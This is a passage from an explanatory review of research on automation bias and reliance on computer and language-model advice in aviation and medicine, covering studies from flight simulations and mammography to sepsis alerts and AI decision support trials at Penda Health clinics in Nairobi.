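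On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so they did not rely on it out of a belief that it was excellent. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

A second experiment, with 144 students, tested whether another person or better instructions would help. Some students worked alone and others worked in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot. On average, they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and pairs did no better than individuals. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so they could not watch the screen all the time, but real co-pilots have other work too.

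Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference, and neither did telling students in advance that they must check each one. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 but did not reduce omissions. One likely reason is that a wrong instruction appears on the screen, where a trained student can question it, whereas nothing reminds the student to look for an unannounced event.

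Students playing a flight game have little to lose, so professionals may behave differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights with both kinds of planted error. Making the pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who reported feeling accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, though they may just have been more careful people. In contrast, *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, cites flight simulations in which making students responsible for overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias. Imposed accountability may work best on people who, unlike airline pilots, would not otherwise feel responsible.

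The pilots also tended to remember seeing signs that had not been there but would have justified what they did. Interviews after an accident are therefore a poor way to find out whether someone checked the evidence or only followed the machine.

### Electrocardiograms and mammograms

Doctors have worked with fallible computer advice for decades, because many electrocardiograph machines print a diagnosis next to the trace of the heart's activity. In 2003, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti reported a randomised trial in which 30 residents read traces with and without the printed interpretation. The residents identified 48.9% of the findings correctly without it and 55.4% with it. When the interpretation was wrong, they agreed with it 67.7% of the time when they could see it and made the same mistake 34.6% of the time when they could not. Without the second figure, a reader would attribute about twice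 as many errors to the computer as it caused.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined the same problem in Swedish primary care. The software had diagnosed one of these two heart-rhythm disorders in 988 patients, and it was wrong in 89 of them. Doctors failed to correct 36 of the 89 errors, and 12 patients received anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clots but can cause bleeding) that they did not need. The study relied on past records, so it does not show how many of the 36 errors the doctors would have made without the software. It also did not cover patients whose disorder the software had missed.

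The largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and saw a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
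|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so the differences combine the harm of a bad suggestion with the lost benefit of a good one. Users would also soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time.

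Other mammography programs mark suspicious areas on the image, and readers can make errors of omission when the program leaves a cancer unmarked. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues found that readers with such prompts recognised fewer of the cancers the program had missed than readers without prompts. In 2013, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed a study of 50 readers. They found that the prompts raised detection of relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less skilled readers, but lowered detection of difficult cancers by 14.5 points among the six most skilled.

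This is consistent with the finding that experience protects people. The most skilled readers could find difficult cancers by themselves, so they had more to lose from a program that missed them. But the larger figure is based on only six readers and 15 difficult cancers.

A systematic review by Goddard and colleagues (2012) combined several studies and estimated that wrong advice made a wrong decision 26% more likely. Another widely repeated figure is that clinicians abandon their own correct decisions for a computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* quotes it from a study of a computerised diagnostic system, almost certainly the trial of QMR and Iliad, where the 117 dropped diagnoses amount to 6% of 1,944 cases. The limit on the length of each list may explain some of the dropped diagnoses, so the figure is weak evidence of automation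 bias.

### Errors planted in a language model's advice

Language models explain their advice in fluent prose, which could make their errors harder to notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included training in critically evaluating AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each case, along with their usual resources. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

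Three assessors who did not know which group a physician was in scored the answers. Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

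These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that had them. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

The trial is strong evidence that 20 hours of training does not make physicians immune to wrong advice. It cannot show how much the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Like the mammogram experiment, it had no group without AI, so a bad score on a flawed case may mean that the physician believed the wrong recommendation, or that the physician could not solve the case and had no correct answer to copy.

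### Rejecting good advice

People can also lose accuracy by ignoring correct advice from a machine. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when the algorithm is known to be more accurate than the alternative. In experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), people who had seen an algorithm make forecasts, including some mistakes, became less willing to bet on it. They often preferred a human forecaster even though they had just seen that person do worse.

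Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. They moved further towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. Professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight, which reduced their accuracy.

The two sets of results are compatible. In the first set, seeing the algorithm fail put people off using it, and most participants in the second set had not seen it fail. In later experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

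A recent study of doctors allows a comparison between the harm of rejecting good advice and the harm of following bad advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin disease. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw the answer of a language-model system called CORA, along with the textbook and guideline passages it had used, and could change their answer. The researchers recorded both answers, so they could count changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

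| | Cases | Physician ended with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right | 171 | 110 (64.3%) |
| Physician right at first, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 (64.6%) |

The physicians lost 17 correct answers in the cases where CORA was wrong, and they missed 61 chances to correct their own mistakes. Failing to take good advice therefore led to more than three times as many wrong answers as taking bad advice. CORA was right on 87.5% of the questions, and the physicians would have scored higher by copying all its answers. That does not make copying a good policy for patients, because the 17 errors might be more harmful than the 61.

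These figures do not show algorithm aversion either, because nobody tested whether the physicians would have rejected the same advice just as often from a human colleague. As in the trial of QMR and Iliad, nobody answered twice without the program, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

### When advice helps on balance

Advice can change a person's score only when one of the two is right and the other is wrong. Let G be the share of cases in which the program is right and the person would be wrong alone, and B the share in which it is the other way round. If the person adopts right advice at rate r in the first group, and wrong advice at rate w in the second, then:

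change in accuracy = G × r − B × w

The figures in the following table are invented, with the program's errors taken to be independent of the person's. The program is right 85% of the time. G is the share of cases in which the program is right and the person alone would be wrong, and B is the share in which the program is wrong and the person alone would be right. For someone who is right 70% of the time alone, G is 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5% and B is 0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5%. For someone who is right 90% of the time alone, G is 8.5% and B is 13.5%.

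| Person's accuracy alone | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 50% | +7.5 points |
| 70% | 30% | 90% | −1.8 points |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | −2.5 points |
| 90% | 60% | 20% | +2.4 points |

G − B always equals the program's accuracy minus the person's. Someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong follows both at the same rate, and so gains only if the program is more accurate than they are. The expert in the last row is more accurate than the program but still gains, by following right advice more often than wrong. A novice can lose accuracy even with a program more accurate than they are if the program's errors are unusually persuasive, as in the second row.

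A remedy for automation bias that makes people more suspicious of all advice lowers both r and w. For the first person in the table, that would do more harm than good. A useful remedy has to lower w without lowering r too much, so researchers need to test it on right and wrong advice separately.

### Explanations and citations

Explanations ought to help people recognise wrong advice, since they can check the machine's reasons. In a trial that *AI Consilium* (2026) cites as evidence of overreliance, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this on 457 clinicians, who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. For half of the clinicians, the program also highlighted the areas of the chest X-ray that had supposedly influenced the prediction.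 When the model was biased, these areas were often irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians.

Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without the highlighting and 4.4 points with it. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without the highlighting and 9.1 points with it, but the difference between these two losses was not significant. Unlike the mammogram and ChatGPT experiments, this trial measured clinicians without advice, so its results show that the biased model made them less accurate than they were alone.

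Written explanations can lower diagnostic accuracy, depending on the reader. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which a language model's explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing rationale. Medical students appear to be closer to laypeople. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 novices in which misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct ones were no better than no explanation.

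The passages CORA displayed had a similar double effect on physicians. Each physician judged whether the passages supported CORA's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | None did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong one of their own | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

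The physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when no passage seemed to support it, but gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when one did. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look well founded even when the passage lacks the evidence needed to establish it.

The table does not prove that the passages caused the changes. The physicians already knew CORA's answer when they rated the passages, so those who found the answer convincing may have rated them more favourably. The table also includes few wrong answers. A better experiment would randomly pair right and wrong answers with relevant, irrelevant or contradictory passages, or with no passage.

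### Confidence signals and answering first

A program could instead show its users when to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this on 72 physicians with AI training. All the physicians received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with errors planted in three of the recommendations. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light with a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation. The rating was the average of ratings from three other language models.

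The group with the signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most promising result for any remedy tested by giving doctors advice with planted errors, but the true benefit could be very small. The trial tested the two signals only together, so the benchmark figure may have contributed nothing.

A larger doubt is whether the traffic light would work on errors that language models make on their own. The researchers inserted the errors in this experiment by hand, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make them too. When a model makes a mistake, perhaps because a case resembles a more common disease, other models may make the same mistake and give it a green light. Physicians would then have more reason to believe the mistake than if they had seen no signal.

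Another proposal is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with members of the public choosing healthier ingredients for meals. They also tried to make people think first by delaying the advice or showing it only on request. As a group, these three measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants liked them less, and those who generally enjoy thinking hard benefited most.

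The evidence from doctors is less encouraging. Every physician in the CORA study answered first, and they still gave up 17 correct answers. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which language models improved diagnosis whether clinicians saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, and neither order was clearly better overall. Answering first could still protect people from wrong advice, because it might also make them less willing to accept right advice, and the two effects could offset each other in an overall comparison.

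### Detection rates after doctors get used to AI

All of these experiments measure people while they have the machine's advice. A separate worry is that regular use might make doctors worse when they work without the machine. At Leeds, the surgeons' results slipped back towards their earlier level after the program's trial ended, but a loss of skill would take results below that level.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill among doctors at four centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and it was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the software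 was introduced and the three months after.

| | Before the software | Afterwards, software off | Afterwards, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without the software, the detection rate fell by 6 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the decline remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. If using the software lowers a doctor's unaided performance, earlier trials in which the same doctors worked with and without it exaggerated its benefit.

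But this was a before-and-after comparison, like the multicentre study of the Leeds program, and much else changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have inspected each bowel more quickly, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report inspection times. Detection with the software on was also lower than it had been before anyone used it, which would be expected if the patients or the working conditions had changed.

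The decline was also concentrated in a few doctors. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, which was not significant. Rates also fell most at the centres where they were initially high. This pattern would appear if a few doctors had an unusually good three months and then returned to normal.

If the software did cause the decline, the doctors may have paid less attention on days when it wasn't marking the screen for them. That seems more likely than a loss of skill, because they had 28 years of experience on average and three months is a short time in which to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used such software. Habits of attention might recover faster than skill, but patients examined before then would be no better off than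 if the doctors had lost skill.

A study covering three years instead of six months found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors from 2021 to 2023 at a centre where half of the rooms had similar software, and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies on matched patients. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved even in the rooms without the software, while those who started lower did not change significantly. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so general improvement at the centre could have hidden a small loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, points out that the research team included developers of the software and that none of the doctors were beginners.

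Neither study can therefore settle whether AI erodes skill, and neither applies to trainees, who might never acquire the skill. A better test would randomly assign doctors, rather than dates, to work with or without the software for a year or more, then compare how the two groups perform without it.

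## Learned alerts and language models as medical advisers, 2016–2026

Building a diagnostic program by hand could take years, as it did with QMR's disease profiles. Over the past decade, developers have instead had computers learn from hospital records or text. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) write that the need for detailed expert data had kept the earlier Bayesian programs from spreading. Eric Horvitz, who helped build Pathfinder and Vista, co-wrote the paper.

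### Learning from records and text

Many hospital alerts use logistic regression, which turns findings into a probability P with this formula:

log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is a finding, and each b is a weight that the computer fits to the records of past patients. A simple-Bayes model can take the same form, with the logarithm of a likelihood ratio as each weight, but regression fits all the weights together. When a laboratory reports one test under two names, simple-Bayes counts its likelihood ratio of 4.5 twice, while a regression trained on such records would share the 4.5 between the two reports. The constant b₀ reflects how common the disease was in the records, so it can be wrong in a new hospital.

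A language model learns by predicting the next word in very large amounts of text, and further training steers it towards answers that people rate highly. A doctor can describe a case to it in ordinary prose and no longer has to translate the findings into coded terms from a list of 4,000. But a blank chat window has no equivalent of the Leeds form, which made doctors look for every sign it listed.

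Pathfinder's builders could also look up the probability of a feature in a disease and correct it, but a language model has no table of these probabilities. Nor does it have Pathfinder's explicit utility for each combination of diagnosis and disease. When it tells someone to stay at home or go to hospital, it is applying some threshold, but nobody has stated the losses behind that threshold.

In 2024, *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 could set out its reasoning as clinicians do without losing accuracy. The paper proposed that doctors could use this reasoning to judge whether the model's answers were right. However, the reasoning is more text from the same model. In the experiments on wrong advice, plausible supporting text sometimes persuaded doctors to give up a correct answer.

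### Sepsis alerts in new hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many US hospitals run software that checks every patient's record for signs of sepsis. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic medical records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a logistic regression that hundreds of hospitals adopted.

Researchers usually score such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on more than 38,000 hospital stays, in which the model scored 0.63. At the threshold they examined, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis,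 yet raised an alert for 18% of all patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests, so the model did worse than guessing in at least one of them.

One likely fault was that the model used antibiotic orders as evidence of sepsis. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order comes too late to help. In 2022, Epic released a second version without this fault. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). For comparison, they set the threshold in each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis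 cases. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score (0 to 100) needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 3.5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

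The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC at the same sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Some of the gain may come from the local tuning rather than the new design.

When the Leeds program moved to other hospitals, it was hard to tell whether its accuracy fell because diseases occurred in different proportions or because the findings meant something different. Here the figures make it possible to separate the two causes. Flags were right more often at MetroHealth than at Michigan, even though MetroHealth had the least sepsis, which on its own would have made its flags the least reliable. A flag was therefore much stronger evidence of sepsis at MetroHealth. Half the patients there left within about five hours, and a model can probably tell most of them from a patient with sepsis easily. Patients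 at Michigan stayed longer, and more of them may have had other serious illnesses that look similar to sepsis.

The thresholds also show that the same score can indicate a different probability at different hospitals. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copies another's threshold could miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts.

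The 60% excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, whom the researchers left out on Epic's advice. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model could flag in advance only about 42 of every 100 patients with sepsis there.

Staff get repeated false alarms because the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. When every high score is counted, only one in 69 at Michigan and one in 24 at Emory came within four hours before sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts about a patient for a period after the first, and simulated a gap of eight hours. When the model was right, its first warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians placed orders indicating that they suspected sepsis. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than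 100 organisations still used the old one.

These results all measure the accuracy of the programs alone, and the evidence that sepsis alerts help patients is weaker. In 2022, a team from Johns Hopkins University reported that, among sepsis patients flagged by an alert called TREWS, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. But clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed wards, or to patients whose sepsis is easier to recognise and treat, and this could explain some of the difference. In 2024, researchers at the University of California San Diego reported that the death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments adopted an alert called COMPOSER. This before-and-after comparison has the same weakness as the 1986 study of the Leeds program. Developers of the alerts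 took part in both studies.

### A benchmark that charges for tests

Most tests of language models in medicine present a complete case and ask for the diagnosis. They leave out deciding what to find out, which is the part of the work that value of information describes. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built a benchmark that includes this step. They used 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025, from the same series used to evaluate INTERNIST-1.

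Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or program then asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers each request but offers no interpretation. If the published case has no result for a test, this model invents one that fits the rest of the case, because a reply of "not available" would reveal that the test did not lead toward the diagnosis. Each round of questions costs $300, the price of a visit, and tests cost what a large US health system charges for them. Another language model judges whether the final diagnosis is close enough to the correct one to lead to much the same treatment.

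The team also built MAI-DxO, a program in which one language model plays five roles. The first role is to keep a ranked list of three diseases with probabilities, and the second is to pick up to three tests that best separate them. The third is to argue against the leading diagnosis, the fourth is to oppose expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth is to check for errors. The table shows results with OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025 that the leading models of late 2026 have long since surpassed.

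| | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. All 21 were generalists, who in practice would refer many of these patients to a specialist. The researchers also barred them from using search engines, language models or any other online source, partly because the answers were online. The physicians spent under 12 minutes on each case. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, but that does not explain the gap, since the programs did slightly better on those cases than on the rest. The results show that o3 could draw on far more information about rare diseases than a generalist can remember, but they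 do not show how it compares with a hospital's doctors working normally. Every patient in the benchmark was also ill, so it cannot measure how often the program would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

The comparison between o3 alone and MAI-DxO is more informative, because both used the same model on the same cases. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. By itself, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO considered poisons in the hospital from the start, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Nori and colleagues thought that o3 alone "seemed to lack a theory of information value", because it ordered reasonable tests but not the ones that would provide the most information for their cost.

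But MAI-DxO has only part of such a theory. It chooses tests that separate the leading diseases at low cost, which is close to how early versions of Pathfinder chose observations before they had utilities. In the invented lymph-node case, it might choose the weaker test if it were cheap, although that test has no value by itself. To detect this, a program needs a measure of how harmful each mistake would be, but the benchmark counts all wrong diagnoses equally. The model also generates its probabilities when prompted to update them "in a Bayesian manner", and nobody can trace them to likelihoods in a table.

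Without utilities, the results also cannot show which version of MAI-DxO is best. The combined panels cost $4,788 more per case than the budgeted version and get 5.6 more cases right in every hundred, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. That would be worth paying to diagnose a curable cancer, but not a condition that clears up by itself. The dollar figures also leave out pain, risk and waiting time, which Pathfinder's builders tried to include in the cost of an observation.

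### Doctors working with a language model

The first well-known trial of physicians' accuracy when aided by a language model used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Assessors who did not know which group a physician was in graded both the reasoning and the diagnosis.

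The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test any of these explanations, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians spent 519 seconds on each case with GPT-4 and 565 without it.

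GPT-4, now a very old model, already scored far above the physicians who were using it, so its age does not explain the result. A stronger model would have widened the gap unless the physicians had also used it differently.

How much a language model helps a doctor also depends on the kind of question. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial, run from November 2023 to April 2024, that asked 92 physicians what to do for patients rather than what was wrong with them. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6 points higher than those without it. Such questions have several acceptable answers and many details to remember, so a doctor can take useful suggestions from the model without having to abandon a diagnosis.

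Later trials changed how doctors and the model worked together. *From Tool to Teammate* reports the trial by Everett and colleagues that varied when clinicians saw the model's opinion. After the disappointing result with GPT-4, its designers built a customised version of that model. The clinician and the model each assessed the case, and the model then compared the two assessments and commented on where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 82% to 85% with this help and 75% with conventional resources. The trial had no group with an ordinary chat window, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the new procedure. The earlier trial suggests that a good part of it did, since access to GPT-4 alone had added almost nothing.

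Training is another possible remedy. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 60 physicians took a 20-hour course on using AI and then diagnosed written cases. Those given GPT-4o scored about 71%, and those with only conventional resources scored 43%. As in the related trial with planted errors, everyone had taken the course, so the result does not measure the benefit of training. The physicians without the model also scored much lower than the American ones had, which left more room for improvement.

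### Errors and outcomes in Nairobi

Written cases cannot show what happens when busy doctors treat real patients. The largest field studies come from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship.

Penda's first language-model tool, in 2024, gave advice when an officer clicked a button. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version, AI Consult, runs in the background and checks the record each time the officer finishes a section. A green tick means it has found no problem, and a yellow bell means there is advice the officer can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but need not follow it. AI Consult used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, because models that reason at length would have answered too late.

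The designers had to learn when advice is useful. They first ran the check as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. They also rewrote the model's instructions and examples to make the alerts less demanding, because the tool flagged gaps in the patient's history that nobody at Penda had time to fill. Those instructions now serve as a decision threshold, although they contain no probabilities or losses.

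*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without the tool over almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Penda had in effect assigned the officers at random. Physicians who did not know about the tool looked for errors in the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, diagnostic errors were 16% less frequent with the tool (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and treatment errors were 13% less frequent (7% to 18%). Diagnostic errors occurred in roughly 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in 57% without it and 49% with it.

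Officers who had the tool also received coaching, while the comparison group received neither. In the first month, when officers had only the tool and some initial training, they left serious alerts unresolved almost as often as officers in the comparison group, who were not shown the alerts. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small and not significant. Penda then sped up the software, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote it, and showed each officer how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. Unresolved alerts fell from over a third of visits to a fifth, and the errors fell too. As at Leeds, part of the benefit may have come from feedback and attention, which a clinic could provide without a computer's advice.

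The physicians also judged care only from written records. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, and the tool prompts officers to write down a fuller history. Some of the improvement may therefore be better documentation of the same care. When two physicians read the same record, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped analyse it.

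When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial that mainly examined patients' outcomes. The trial included 103 clinical officers and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days in mid-2025. The tool still used GPT-4o.

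| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Adjusted odds of failure | 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08) | 1 |
| Deaths and hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |
| Odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) | 1 |
| Odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) | 1 |

The tool clearly improved the records again, but treatment failure rates did not differ significantly between officers with the tool and those without it. The adjusted figure favours the tool, though the raw percentages do not, because the two groups' patients were spread very differently across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more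 per 1,000 patients.

These results are compatible. If reviewers find a diagnostic error in about a third of visits but treatment fails in only 2%, most of the errors do not harm the patient within two weeks. Many infections clear up whatever the officer writes. An adviser could therefore correct many errors and still prevent few failures. Rare but serious errors matter most, but the researchers were told that detecting a modest effect on deaths and admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

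Some benefits would also appear only after 14 days. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, an officer describes hearing a murmur in a baby's heart that she believes she would have missed without the tool. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. A baby sent home with that defect might well have counted as a success two weeks later, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

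The officers also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Only 4% of the alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, so at Penda more was lost by neglecting good advice than by following bad advice. Unlike the 2025 rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

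The comparison group may also have learned from the tool. In the 2025 study, the share of visits that began with a serious alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who had the tool, which suggests that they had started to avoid the mistakes it flagged. The trial began four days after that study ended. Any officers who had the tool in the study but not in the trial could have kept those habits, which would have made the tool look less useful.

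### Calibration

A program's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the diagnoses to which it gives a 70% chance are right. Nobody can use uncalibrated probabilities to choose an action. In the invented case, diagnosing Hodgkin's disease is the better choice if its probability is above 6.25%. If a model lists the disease only as "less likely", the pathologist can't tell whether its probability is 5% or 10%. Even a stated figure of 5% helps only if the model's probabilities are calibrated.

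OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that, before OpenAI trained the model to be an assistant, the probabilities it assigned to its answers on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy. The match was clearly worse after that training. People evidently prefer some qualities in an answer that have little to do with honest uncertainty. Diagnosing a patient is also much harder than answering a multiple-choice question, because the right diagnosis may not be among the options considered.

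Penda's traffic lights provide a rough check under real conditions. Korom and colleagues compared the tool's final colour for each part of a visit with the errors physicians found in that part. They included visits in which the tool ran without showing the officer its output.

| Final colour | Error in history-taking | Error in choice of tests | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
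| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

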